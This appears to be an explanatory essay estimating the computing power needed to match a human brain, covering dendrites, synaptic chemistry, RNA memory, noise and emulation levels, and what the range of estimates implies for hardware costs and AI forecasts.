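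These savings don't mean dendrites can be ignored. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, predictions became significantly worse, so the model needs to combine inputs nonlinearly. It also needed 10 to 20 memories, more than most simple neuron models have. Branch-ELM did worse when the researchers assigned inputs to branches without regard to which ones were neighbours, which suggests the position of a synapse matters.

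The larger doubt is about the simulation, because all of these models imitate a simulated neuron that receives random input. Neuroscientists can't yet record the full pattern of signals arriving at a neuron's dendrites in a living brain. The simulation may leave out important behavior, or it may include behavior that random input rarely triggers. The threshold of 0.991 is also a convention. Since a neuron is silent in most milliseconds, a model with that score can still predict many false spikes, and a stricter threshold would require a larger model.

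### What a tree structure allows

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a more general reason to expect that modeling dendrites takes only modest compute. Many forms of dendritic computing add up a group of inputs and apply a nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum. In a branching dendritic tree, each input joins the others at one point and flows towards the cell body, so the number of such functions can't exceed the number of inputs.

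Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function. Without dendrites, the cost is

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, gives

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The last two terms are for adding up the ten branches and applying a final nonlinear function at the cell body. Each branch adds only 11 FLOPs. Even one branch for every input would add only about 11 times the original 1,010 FLOPs. A layered artificial network needs more computation because every unit in one layer can receive signals from every unit in the layer below, and a dendritic tree cannot fit that many connections.

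The comparison is less favourable if the model counts only the spikes that arrive, as Carlsmith's main estimate does. At one spike per second, 1,000 synapses receive an average of one spike per millisecond, so the additions cost about one FLOP per millisecond instead of 1,000. If the model still has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, the branches become the main expense:

| Branches per neuron | Added FLOPs per millisecond | Added FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
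|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 10^16 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 10^18 |

Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected a few branches or compartments to be enough, which corresponds to the first row. A model might also avoid recalculating branches that have received no new input. However, spikes can travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, which complicates the one-way flow that the argument assumes. One of Carlsmith's experts, the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann, was not convinced by the argument.

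Dendrites may also reduce the number of neurons a network needs. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* compares networks with and without dendrites that use the same number of operations. If a layer has D neurons with K branches each, and every branch receives D inputs, the layer takes about K·D² operations. Eight neurons without branches take 8² = 64 operations. Four neurons with four branches each also take 4 × 4² = 64, but they have half as many outputs to send to other cells. If real dendrites work like this, they change how the brain's computing is divided between and within cells, but may not increase the total much.

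### Human neurons compared with those of rodents

Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a rat neuron, and human neurons have larger dendrites. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents.

Human neurons are also harder to imitate than rat neurons. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, researchers trained networks with 128 units per layer to predict the output of simulated human and rat neurons. At every depth they tried, the networks predicted the human neuron less accurately. The paper's explanation is that human dendrites have more surface and a more complex shape, and that their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to changes in voltage.

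A lower score doesn't reveal how much more computation a human neuron needs. The test also used the same general type of network that had exaggerated the cost of the rat neuron. As a rough allowance, doubling the branches, hidden units and memories of the smallest Branch-ELM would take

(90 + 30) × 60 + 60 × 30 = 9,000 multiplications per millisecond

This is four times as many as before. It would raise the estimate for the cerebrum from 10^17 to about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

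Part of the human advantage may lie in the wiring between cells. *Of mice and men* reports computer reconstructions of cortical layers 2 and 3 in which human neurons formed more complex networks than mouse neurons, even though human pyramidal cells are farther apart. It attributes the difference to denser dendrites near the cell body. A model that includes every synapse already represents this wiring, so the hardware estimate needs no separate allowance for it.

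### Chemistry at the synapse

Electrical signals in a dendrite also start chemical reactions. Calcium enters through open NMDA receptors and activates CaMKII and other enzymes. The reactions can strengthen or weaken a synapse, and some eventually change which genes are active. *Molecular computation in neurons* (Bhalla, 2014) describes these reactions as a large and mostly hidden layer of computation that determines whether the neuron stores a memory of an event.

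Upinder Bhalla, a neuroscientist in Bangalore, put the rate of this chemical computing at about 10^6 computations per second per neuron. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, that is 100 per second at each synapse. The whole brain would perform

10^11 neurons × 10^6 = 10^17 computations per second

At one FLOP each, this equals the top of Carlsmith's range, and at ten FLOPs each, it would be ten times the top. The figure assumes that reactions at different synapses are separate computations and that a model has to follow each one. If thousands of synapses follow the same simple rule, a model can apply the rule when a spike arrives and skip the intermediate steps.

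Some of the chemistry depends on timing to within a few milliseconds. In one common form of learning, a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives just before the neuron fires and weaker if it arrives just after. A program can model this by storing the time of the last spike and calculating how much its chemical trace has faded when the next spike arrives. This might take 20 FLOPs per spike, a fifth of the 100 that Carlsmith allows, at the high end, for transmitting a signal across a synapse. It also avoids updating every synapse each millisecond, which would take 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at ten FLOPs per update.

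Chemistry could also let a neuron recognise slow sequences. Earlier work showed that dendrites respond about 40% more strongly when signals arrive in order from the tip of a branch towards the cell body than in the opposite order, if the whole sequence takes about 40 milliseconds. Many sequences in behaviour are slower, and *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry* uses simulations to show how a dendrite might recognise them. Molecules that react at one synapse diffuse along the branch and can affect how a neighbouring synapse responds to a later signal.

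A simulation of this process would have to track concentrations along the dendrites. Suppose that it divides 11.6 millimetres of dendrite into pieces 10 micrometres long and follows ten substances in each, with 10 FLOPs per substance and 10 updates per second:

1,160 pieces × 10 substances × 10 FLOPs × 10 updates per second ≈ 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron

This again gives about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Pieces a tenth as long would raise it to 10^18. Diffusion is slow, so simulating it takes far fewer updates per second than simulating electrical activity. This partly makes up for the larger number of variables.

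In a later talk, Bhalla went further, suggesting that a single neuron may correspond to an entire node of a deep network. He credits computation inside cells for the brain's ability to do far more on 20 watts than giant AI server farms do. That performance is evidence of the brain's efficiency, but it doesn't show whether the efficiency comes from chemistry within cells or from the way cells are connected.

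### Two much higher estimates

Counting individual proteins gives a far larger estimate. Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, argues that AI forecasters underestimate the brain because they count only neurons and synapses. A cell contains about a billion protein molecules, some of which work as switches. Thagard multiplies this number by 100 billion neurons and then by a million, his guess at how many neurons one hormone-releasing neuron can influence. He concludes that the brain performs about 10^23 calculations per second, but Carlsmith's review lists his estimate as 10^21.

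Thagard's calculation contains an arithmetical error. A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, not 10^17, so his method should give 10^26. More seriously, he multiplies a number of proteins by a number of connected cells, which can't give calculations per second without a figure for how often each protein acts. The estimate also treats every protein as a processor, although many only support the cell's structure or carry out routine chemistry. Thagard acknowledges that it may not be legitimate to count them all.

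His broader point is stronger than his number. Hormones and other chemical messengers reach neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them, and they influence mood, attention and decisions. A model that left them out might make poor decisions. But their effects last from seconds to days, so including them takes little computation. If each neuron responded to 100 such messengers, with 10 FLOPs for each and 10 updates per second, simulating the brain would take another 10^15 FLOP/s.

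Dettmers reached 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s by a different method. He compared a neuron to a small convolutional network, which applies the same set of weights, called a filter, to many parts of its input. Each dendrite becomes a filter that covers its branches and five time steps. The filter has 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 entries for a granule cell and 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 for a Purkinje cell.

Nearly all of the total comes from the cerebellum, mainly because of the size assigned to Purkinje cells. But 100 million Purkinje cells with 100,000 synapses each have about 10^13 synapses altogether. To reach 10^21 FLOP/s, each synapse would have to account for about 100 million operations per second, although a synaptic signal lasts milliseconds. Dettmers also says that the cerebrum carries out almost all of the brain's important functions, so his figure is a poor guide to the computing needed for most human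 tasks.

He calls his estimate a lower bound because it leaves out protein signalling, gene regulation and several other processes, but it would be a lower bound only if a neuron needed the convolutions. Spieler and colleagues reproduced a simulated pyramidal cell with about 10^7 FLOP/s. Even if each Purkinje cell needed 1,000 times that, all of them together would need 10^18 FLOP/s.

### The case for storing memories in molecules

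Neuroscientists generally assume that long-term memories are stored as patterns of synaptic strength. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist at Rutgers University, has argued for years that they are stored elsewhere. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can run straight back to its nest, so it must track distances and directions and combine them. Animals in conditioning experiments learn how long after a signal the food or shock will come. Gallistel concludes from such behaviour that brains store numbers, in a form that later calculations can use.

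He thinks a synapse is badly suited to this. Its strength depends on how many times two events occurred together, the delay between them and the time between repetitions. Different combinations of these can produce the same strength, so the brain couldn't recover the delay from it. A chain molecule such as RNA could hold a number directly in the order of its units, just as DNA holds the instructions for building proteins. Cells already have enzymes that copy, cut and read such chains.

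The best evidence that a single neuron can store a duration comes from Purkinje cells. In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained these cells in ferrets by stimulating the fibres that lead directly to them, with a fixed delay of a few hundred milliseconds between the first stimulus and the second. The cells learned to pause their firing at a time that matched the delay. Blocking the nearby inhibitory cells did not abolish the pause, and the researchers concluded that the timing mechanism was inside the Purkinje cell.

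The stored delay is hard to explain if learning only makes a synapse stronger or weaker. But the experiment didn't identify the molecule that stored it, and a chain of reactions whose speed changes with training might store the delay without any code. A model could represent the result with one stored number and a timer, which would take a few FLOPs per millisecond.

Two other experiments suggest that memories may be stored outside synapses, though both have alternative explanations. In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice a drug that blocks protein production just after the mice had learned to fear a place. The mice no longer froze there, and the neurons involved had lost their strengthened synapses. Yet the mice froze when the researchers used light to activate those neurons. The memory had survived without the strengthening, but so had the pattern of connections between the neurons,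 which might have stored it.

In 2018, researchers in David Glanzman's laboratory took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into untrained slugs. The recipients reacted more strongly to touch, as the shocked slugs did. RNA could cause this heightened response, called sensitisation, by changing which genes are active. The experiment doesn't show that RNA can carry the content of a particular memory, such as a place or a duration.

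There is also strong evidence that synapses store memories. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear the stimulation of a particular set of nerve fibres. Weakening the synapses of those fibres removed the fear response, and strengthening them again restored it. Gallistel could reply that the synapses only give access to a memory stored elsewhere. That is possible, but nobody has yet read a memory from a molecule or written one into it.

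### An RNA computer

In *An RNA-based theory of natural universal computation* (2022), Hessameddin Akhlaghpour proposed a way for RNA to compute as well as store information. His models use combinatory logic, a mathematical system in which a program is a string of symbols and each symbol is an instruction for rearranging what follows it. For example, one instruction keeps the next item and deletes the one after. A few such instructions can carry out any calculation a digital computer can perform.

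Brackets have to mark where each item begins and ends. In RNA, two matching stretches of a strand can stick together to form a loop, which could serve as a pair of brackets. In the version Akhlaghpour considers most plausible, enzymes only have to cut the strand and rejoin it at fixed distances from certain marker sequences. Cells have enzymes that cut and join RNA, so the theory doesn't depend on unusual chemistry.

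Akhlaghpour argues that most models of neural networks and of chemical signalling can't perform every possible calculation because they have a fixed number of variables, whereas an RNA strand can grow. But a laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, and people fail at calculations that are too long to keep in mind, so matching human performance doesn't require unlimited memory. Akhlaghpour's paper shows that an RNA-based computer is chemically conceivable, but he acknowledges that nobody has found one in a living cell.

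An RNA computer would also be slow. If 1,000 enzymes worked at once in every neuron and each made one edit per second, the brain would make

10^11 neurons × 1,000 edits per second = 10^14 edits per second

At 10 FLOPs per edit, a computer would need 10^15 FLOP/s to simulate 10^14 edits per second. The brain's energy supply would allow far more edits. Rejoining a strand takes at least one ATP molecule, and the brain can supply at most about 2 × 10^20 of these per second, so it could make at most about 2 × 10^20 edits per second.

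Molecular storage could make a much larger difference to memory. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. Each unit of RNA is one of four types, which amounts to two bits. If every neuron kept a million units for memory, the brain would hold

10^11 neurons × 10^6 units × 2 bits = 2 × 10^17 bits, or 25,000 terabytes

This is about 40 to 400 times the synaptic total. A computer could store it without extra arithmetic while the memories were idle.

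Reading the memories would take little computation at the speed of known enzymes. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA handles a few dozen units per second, so a similar enzyme could recover about 10 bytes in the second or so that a person takes to remember something. To recover a detailed memory, many enzymes would have to read different strands at once. If every neuron had 1,000 of them, each reading 50 units per second, the brain would read 5 × 10^15 units per second. At one FLOP per unit, that is 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, well within Carlsmith's range.

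## When processes inside a cell must be reproduced

A count of the spikes arriving at a neuron leaves out the work done inside it by dendrites, enzymes at synapses and possibly RNA. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that a process inside a cell matters only through the signals the cell sends out, an idea he credits to Dario Amodei. On that principle, a model has to include this work only if it affects those signals.

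### What a model can leave out

A person performs a task by moving muscles, for example to speak or type, and the commands for those movements pass from cell to cell. If a model replaced a neuron and sent the same signals in response to the same inputs, the other cells would behave as before, and so would the person.

"The same inputs" has to include past inputs, because neurons learn. We can describe a neuron as a device with an internal state s. Each input x changes the state, and the state determines the output y:

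s_next = f(s, x) and y = g(s)

Two internal states are equivalent if they would lead to the same outputs for any future inputs. A model can treat them as one state, even if they differ physically. Suppose a neuron has 10^7 tubulins, each in one of two shapes, and its present and future spikes are affected only by how many are in a given shape. Recording each tubulin's shape would take 10^7 bits, but recording the count takes only 24. If the spikes depend on the whole pattern of shapes, as Hameroff believes, the model must record the whole pattern.

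In *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation*, Cerullo interviewed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds Penrose and Hameroff's theory implausible. Hameroff replied in a comment that neuroscientists ignore the interiors of neurons, which he compared to "viewing all of medicine through dermatology". But Amodei's principle allows for activity inside neurons. It differs from Hameroff's comparison because a process that never alters a neuron's signals can't affect any other cell, while a disease that never reaches the skin can still be one that a skin doctor misses.

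The principle does require a complete list of signals. A spike's shape, as well as its timing, can affect how much neurotransmitter a synapse releases, but most models treat all spikes as identical. Neurons also influence their neighbours through electric fields. Carlsmith thinks these fields probably matter little, because they shift a neighbour's voltage by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

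### Short answers that take a long time to compute

Amodei's principle covers what a model must reproduce, but not how much arithmetic that takes. Several experts Carlsmith consulted expected the arithmetic to be simple because little information enters or leaves a neuron. If neurons fire once per second and the timing of each spike is precise to a millisecond, each spike carries about 10 bits. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses then receives about 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends about 10.

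Carlsmith's counterexample is RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long that is the product of two primes. At these rates a neuron could receive it in 8 to 80 milliseconds. Either prime factor is about 400 bits long, so sending one would take some 40 seconds. Finding the factors took the equivalent of 900 years' work by one processor core running at 2.1 billion ticks per second:

900 years × 3.2 × 10^7 seconds per year × 2.1 × 10^9 ticks per second = 6 × 10^19 ticks

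A one-bit answer can take a lot of computation to find. A single spike could signal whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, but the number of steps needed to find out by known methods can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. The brain as a whole also produces little output for the work it does. The neuroscientist Markus Meister estimated the information rate of various human movements at about 10 to 40 bits per second.

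A table of stored answers would be too large to replace the computation. A neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about 10 bits per millisecond, and the effects of a synaptic signal last some 20 milliseconds. Over that time the neuron receives 200 bits, so the table would need 2^200 entries, or about 10^60. If the neuron's spikes depended only on the last millisecond, 2^10 entries, or about 1,000, would be enough. Carlsmith suspects that someone could turn the limits on a neuron's input and output into a good argument for simplicity, but he doesn't know how that argument would work.

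Energy sets a firmer limit. Each neuron's share of the brain's 20 watts is about 2 × 10^-10 watts. Even if each tick in the RSA-240 calculation erased only one bit, at the Landauer limit, the calculation would use about 0.18 joules, which a neuron would take almost 30 years to supply. At Hameroff's rate of 10^16 operations per second, counting one operation as one tick, the neuron would finish in under two hours, but its energy supply would allow this only if it computed almost reversibly.

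### What evidence of a hidden computation would look like

If a neuron did something like factoring large numbers, a small model should predict its output little better than chance, because no small program gets the factors even nearly right.

Models have predicted much of the activity of real neurons. In results that Carlsmith collected, a simple threshold model predicted 90.5% of the spiking of a neuron in a living animal's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye. Other simple models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons in laboratory preparations. A model of part of the rat hippocampus predicted that region's output from its input, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy while the rat performed a memory task.

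These results leave open the possibility that neurons do something more complicated. Many of the laboratory experiments inject current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, and nobody can control every input to a neuron in a living brain. Carlsmith also compares predicting spikes to predicting a conversation. A listener might learn to predict common sounds, changes in volume and whose turn it is to speak without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. A model of a neuron could similarly miss the spikes that matter most.

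The retina allows a fairer test, because experimenters can control what it sees and record what it sends to the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, says models predict the retina fairly well and that he sees no sign of an unknown kind of computation inside its neurons. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Marblestone attributes this to the difficulty of finding the right settings for the model rather than to an unknown kind of computation, since the worm mostly has to swim and follow food.

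To make the case for a hidden computation, experimenters would need to find spikes that simple models can't predict but that recur when the inputs and the cell's internal state are the same. If the spikes didn't recur, they could be noise. Other cells would also have to use the pattern. A neuron could scramble its inputs so thoroughly that no small model could predict its output, but if the scrambling served no purpose, a model of the brain might work just as well with random numbers in place of that output.

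Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing whether a single neuron can learn to classify handwritten digits, and success would be even more convincing. Paul Christiano finds it hard to describe any function for which even the detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations are a more useful building block than something simpler.

### Why counting parts gives the wrong answer

Estimating a V100 chip's speed by counting its transistors gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, while the actual figure is 10^14. The gap is largely because a single multiplication needs many transistors. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has about 3,000, and one for 32-bit numbers has more than 20,000. Other transistors store numbers, move them or are idle. If tubulins do compute, they might also work in large groups, and counting individual switches would then overestimate their computing power in the same way.

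Simulating every part also takes a lot of computation. The 6502, a processor in early home computers, ran at about a million ticks per second. Michael Steil and colleagues simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer that ran at about a billion ticks per second. The simulation ran at only about a thousand ticks per second, so each simulated tick took about a million ticks of the newer computer. Programs that reproduce the 6502's instructions but not its transistors can run the same games at full speed, because the chip's designers made the instructions work the same way whatever happens inside each transistor.

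Nobody has a list of the brain's instructions, and experiments may not easily provide one. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns but couldn't recover how the chip organises its processing. A biologist studying neurons the same way could mistake a low-level part for the basic unit of thought.

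Counting only the signals that enter and leave a device can also underestimate its computation. The V100 sends and receives about 3 × 10^11 bytes per second, so assuming one operation per byte would underestimate its arithmetic about 300-fold. Hameroff accuses AI researchers of a similar mistake when they count only the signals between neurons. However, engineers can identify the multipliers inside the V100 that do the uncounted work, while nobody has found their equivalent in a microtubule.

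### Levels of emulation

The table lists several levels of emulation from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) alongside a figure that the neuroscientist Henry Markram gave in 2018. Carlsmith and the research group AI Impacts (2015), which studies the future of AI, report the estimates.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
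| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 |
| The cell's metabolism | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Molecules, in real time (Markram) | 4 × 10^29 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The estimates rise because a finer simulation must track more things and update them more often. They are also rough, and Carlsmith notes that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't follow the method used for the others, which would give 10^15 synapses × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 updates per second, or 10^19 FLOPs per second.

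The brain's energy supply would let it erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, and the estimates from the third row down exceed that limit. Those estimates mostly reflect how inefficient it is to simulate molecules with arithmetic.

According to AI Impacts, participants in the 2007 workshop on emulation thought the most plausible levels of detail were those requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. This suggests that few of them expected an emulation to track individual proteins, let alone every tubulin. A computer that only had to do a person's job might need even less detail.

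In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2014 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the neuroscientist says that those involved in the discussion mostly agree that the resulting report was not a real roadmap. He says it concentrated on how to scan the brain's structure and left out system identification, which means working out what an unknown device does. Koene considers this step fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs. His criticism also applies to the levels in the table, since one can't tell from a list of a cell's parts which of them affect its signals.

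### What neurons inherited from simpler cells

Neurons inherited elaborate machinery from single-celled ancestors that sensed, moved and perhaps learned. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution adds complexity rather than simplifying. On this view, natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make use of every helpful mechanism in the cell.

Two other experts drew the opposite conclusion. The first neurons probably did simple jobs, such as contracting a muscle in response to touch, and human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals. Marblestone imagines an early synapse that did little more than move part of a jellyfish when dopamine arrived. Genes have to build such parts from fairly simple instructions, and evolution can reuse them in new circuits only if they work reliably even when some molecules are out of place.

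Both accounts can be true if much of the machinery keeps the cell's signals steady. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce rhythms that control its muscles. Researchers simulated part of this circuit with a three-cell model. They tried more than 20 million combinations of synapse strengths and membrane properties, and found that very different combinations could produce similar rhythms. Gene activity in matching neurons also varies widely from crab to crab, but the levels of different genes rise and fall together within each animal. Marblestone infers that the cell's chemistry steers each neuron towards one of many combinations that work. A model could use any of these combinations and leave out the chemistry that produces them.

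However, Eve Marder, who has studied the circuit for decades, notes that the same mechanisms help it move smoothly between modes of activity, and that most models can't reproduce those transitions. A model might therefore reproduce a single rhythm well but fail when the animal needs to do something else.

Evolution also had to divide the brain's resources between computing and communication. Christiano roughly estimates that neurons send about 10^11 bytes per second to other neurons nearby. With 10^15 FLOP/s of computing, the brain would perform 10,000 FLOPs per byte. With Hameroff's 10^27 operations per second, it would perform 10^16 operations per byte. Carlsmith argues that a brain with a large surplus of computing would have done better to devote more resources to communication. The argument is weaker against microtubules than against other candidates, because a neuron needs them for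 transport anyway, and any computing they did might take up little extra space.

### What noise rules out

Several experts suggested to Carlsmith that noise limits how much the brain can compute, though he didn't try to calculate the limit. The parts of a neuron are unreliable. At some synapses, a given release site responds to fewer than one in ten arriving spikes. The neuroscientist Christof Koch estimated that quantities such as the cell's voltage carry only 6 to 7 bits, or a precision of about 1%.

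Sandberg argued in 2013 that if thought depended on the exact state of each molecule, heat would constantly disrupt it and the brain would behave erratically. Even whole spikes may be too unreliable for an exact code. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large simulation, the network's firing pattern was completely different within half a second. A brain that works despite such disturbances presumably relies on something more stable, such as the average firing of many cells.

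Aaronson asks whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a level of description that captures everything important and treats the molecules below it as random noise. He doesn't claim to know. A change in a single ion channel could grow until it determined whether a neuron fired, and eventually alter a person's choice. But a random influence on a choice isn't a calculation, so a model could draw its own random numbers instead and perform tasks equally well. In Cerullo's interview, Aaronson says that a copy of a brain without those microscopic details could still pass for the original in most situations.

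The brain can also get precise results from imprecise parts by averaging. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 neurons makes the error ten times smaller. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds between sounds at the two ears, although each spike lasts about a millisecond. However, averaging uses many neurons to produce one result, so the brain performs fewer separate calculations than its number of neurons suggests. By one estimate, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. A digital computer has almost no noise to average out and might need to represent only those ten.

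Noise is a stronger objection to fast switching in tubulins than to memory in chain molecules such as DNA and RNA. Heat can easily override the influence of one tubulin on the next, but cells copy DNA very accurately despite thermal noise. A memory stored in RNA could therefore survive it too.

### When internal detail raises the requirement

A process inside the cell increases the computing power needed only if it changes the cell's signals in a way that matters for some task, and if no shortcut reproduces the change. Its cost is then

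number of cells × updates per second × FLOPs per update

where the last two factors describe the cheapest model that works. To add 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a process found in all 10^11 neurons would have to need a million FLOP/s in each. If only 1% of neurons had it, each would need 100 million. The brain's energy supply suggests a ceiling of about 7 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, though that limit isn't airtight.

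Marblestone thinks a synapse could be a fairly complicated finite-state machine with dozens of states, whose response depends on recent spikes, ion concentrations and the mix of chemical messengers around it. If the synapse changes state only when a spike arrives, simulating it takes far less compute than updating it every millisecond. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike. He would find it very strange if the number were in the thousands, because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms and each is partly random.

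Slow processes could also require a lot of compute if enough of them interact. Marblestone mentions evidence that the cortex uses a very large number of neuropeptides. Suppose a neuron had n slow chemical variables, each affecting all the others, and a model used 10 FLOPs per interaction once a second. The model would need about 10n² FLOP/s per neuron, which reaches a million when n is only about 300. If each variable affected just ten others, the neuron would need 10,000 variables to reach the same figure.

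Marblestone says that once researchers can watch individual molecules, they might find faster changes or more complicated logic at synapses. He doesn't expect such findings to change estimates of the brain's computing power by orders of magnitude, but he gives substantial weight to the possibility that his own estimate rests on a basic mistake.

Carlsmith is similarly uncertain. For a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse, he gives about a 75% chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, a 20% chance that the minimum is between 10^17 and 10^21, and a 5% chance that it is above 10^21. The 5% covers the possibility that the brain relies on chemical or physical processes that a cell carries out easily but that take a very large amount of arithmetic to reproduce.

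## What each view implies for hardware and for AI forecasts

At 2026 prices, hardware that performs 10^15 FLOP/s costs about as much as a car, while hardware for 10^27 FLOP/s would cost more than the world economy produces in 200 years. The choice between these estimates therefore matters a great deal to anyone who predicts AI progress from computing power. Several well-known forecasts used this method, but most forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can already do.

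### Chips, power and cost

Rubin, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA began shipping in 2026, performs up to 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 of these chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate of the price of a rack of 72 chips, which is about $108,000 per chip. A computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s needs a quarter of a chip, so it draws 625 watts and costs about $27,000.

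SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the hourly cost of the previous chip, which performs 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, at $2.31 for the largest owners and $5.00 for retail customers who rent it.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin chips | Power | Purchase cost | Cost per hour (GB300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: probably enough | 10^15 | 0.25 | 625 watts | $27,000 | $1–2 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 25 | 63 kilowatts | $2.7 million | $90–200 |
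| Carlsmith: less than a 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 250,000 | 625 megawatts | $27 billion | $0.9–2 million |
| Hameroff, counting one switch as one FLOP | 10^27 | 250 billion | 625 terawatts | $27 quadrillion | $0.9–2 trillion |

The hourly costs matter most for employment. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine with the right software would cost less per hour than almost any worker. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it would cost about as much as a lawyer. At 10^21 FLOP/s, one could be built but would rarely be worth employing.

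The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an earlier NVIDIA chip, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so Colossus 2 could perform about 3 × 10^21. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, or 4 × 10^22 operations per second. Together, those chips could run about 40 brains at 10^21 FLOP/s each, or 40 million at 10^15. A single brain at 10^27 would need 25,000 times as many chips, which would use well over 100 times the electricity the world generates.

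The figures in the table are approximate. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, and buildings and power equipment cost extra. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a figure for complete data centres that implies about $180,000 and 3.9 kilowatts per chip, both more than 50% above the table's figures. On the other hand, Rubin is about four times faster with 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guesses would be precise enough.

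Memory matters more at the low end of the compute estimates. A quarter of a chip can perform 10^15 FLOP/s, but it can't hold 60 to 600 terabytes of synaptic weights. A Rubin rack has about 75 terabytes of fast memory, so storing every synapse's weight would take one to eight racks, costing $8 million to $62 million. An AI system that matched the brain's performance with fewer stored numbers would avoid much of that cost.

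### How long a higher estimate would delay the hardware

If computers become cheaper at a steady rate, a higher estimate of the brain's computing power postpones the date at which a given budget can buy enough hardware:

delay = log2(higher estimate / lower estimate) × doubling time

The logarithm gives the number of times performance per dollar must double. Going from 10^15 to 10^27 requires a factor of 10^12. Each factor of ten takes 3.32 doublings, so the total is 12 × 3.32, or about 40 doublings.

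For each quarter between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It then fitted an exponential trend, which gave a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3.

| Increase from 10^15 to | Doublings | Delay at 1.7 years each | Delay at 1.4 to 2.3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 6.6 | 11 years | 9–15 years |
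| 10^21 | 19.9 | 34 years | 28–46 years |
| 10^27 | 39.9 | 68 years | 56–92 years |

On these assumptions, the $27,000 that buys 10^15 FLOP/s in 2026 would buy 10^27 FLOP/s in the mid-2090s. Three years of uneven data are a weak basis for a forecast of about 70 years. In that period, performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

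A larger budget brings the date forward. A buyer with $1 billion needs the price of 10^27 FLOP/s to fall 27-million-fold, which takes about 25 doublings, or 42 years. The computing used to train leading language models has grown faster, doubling every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and 40 doublings at that pace would take 17 years. But much of that growth comes from higher spending, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold each year. A company that spent $1 billion on training this year and kept to that trend would be spending more than the world economy's annual output within ten years.

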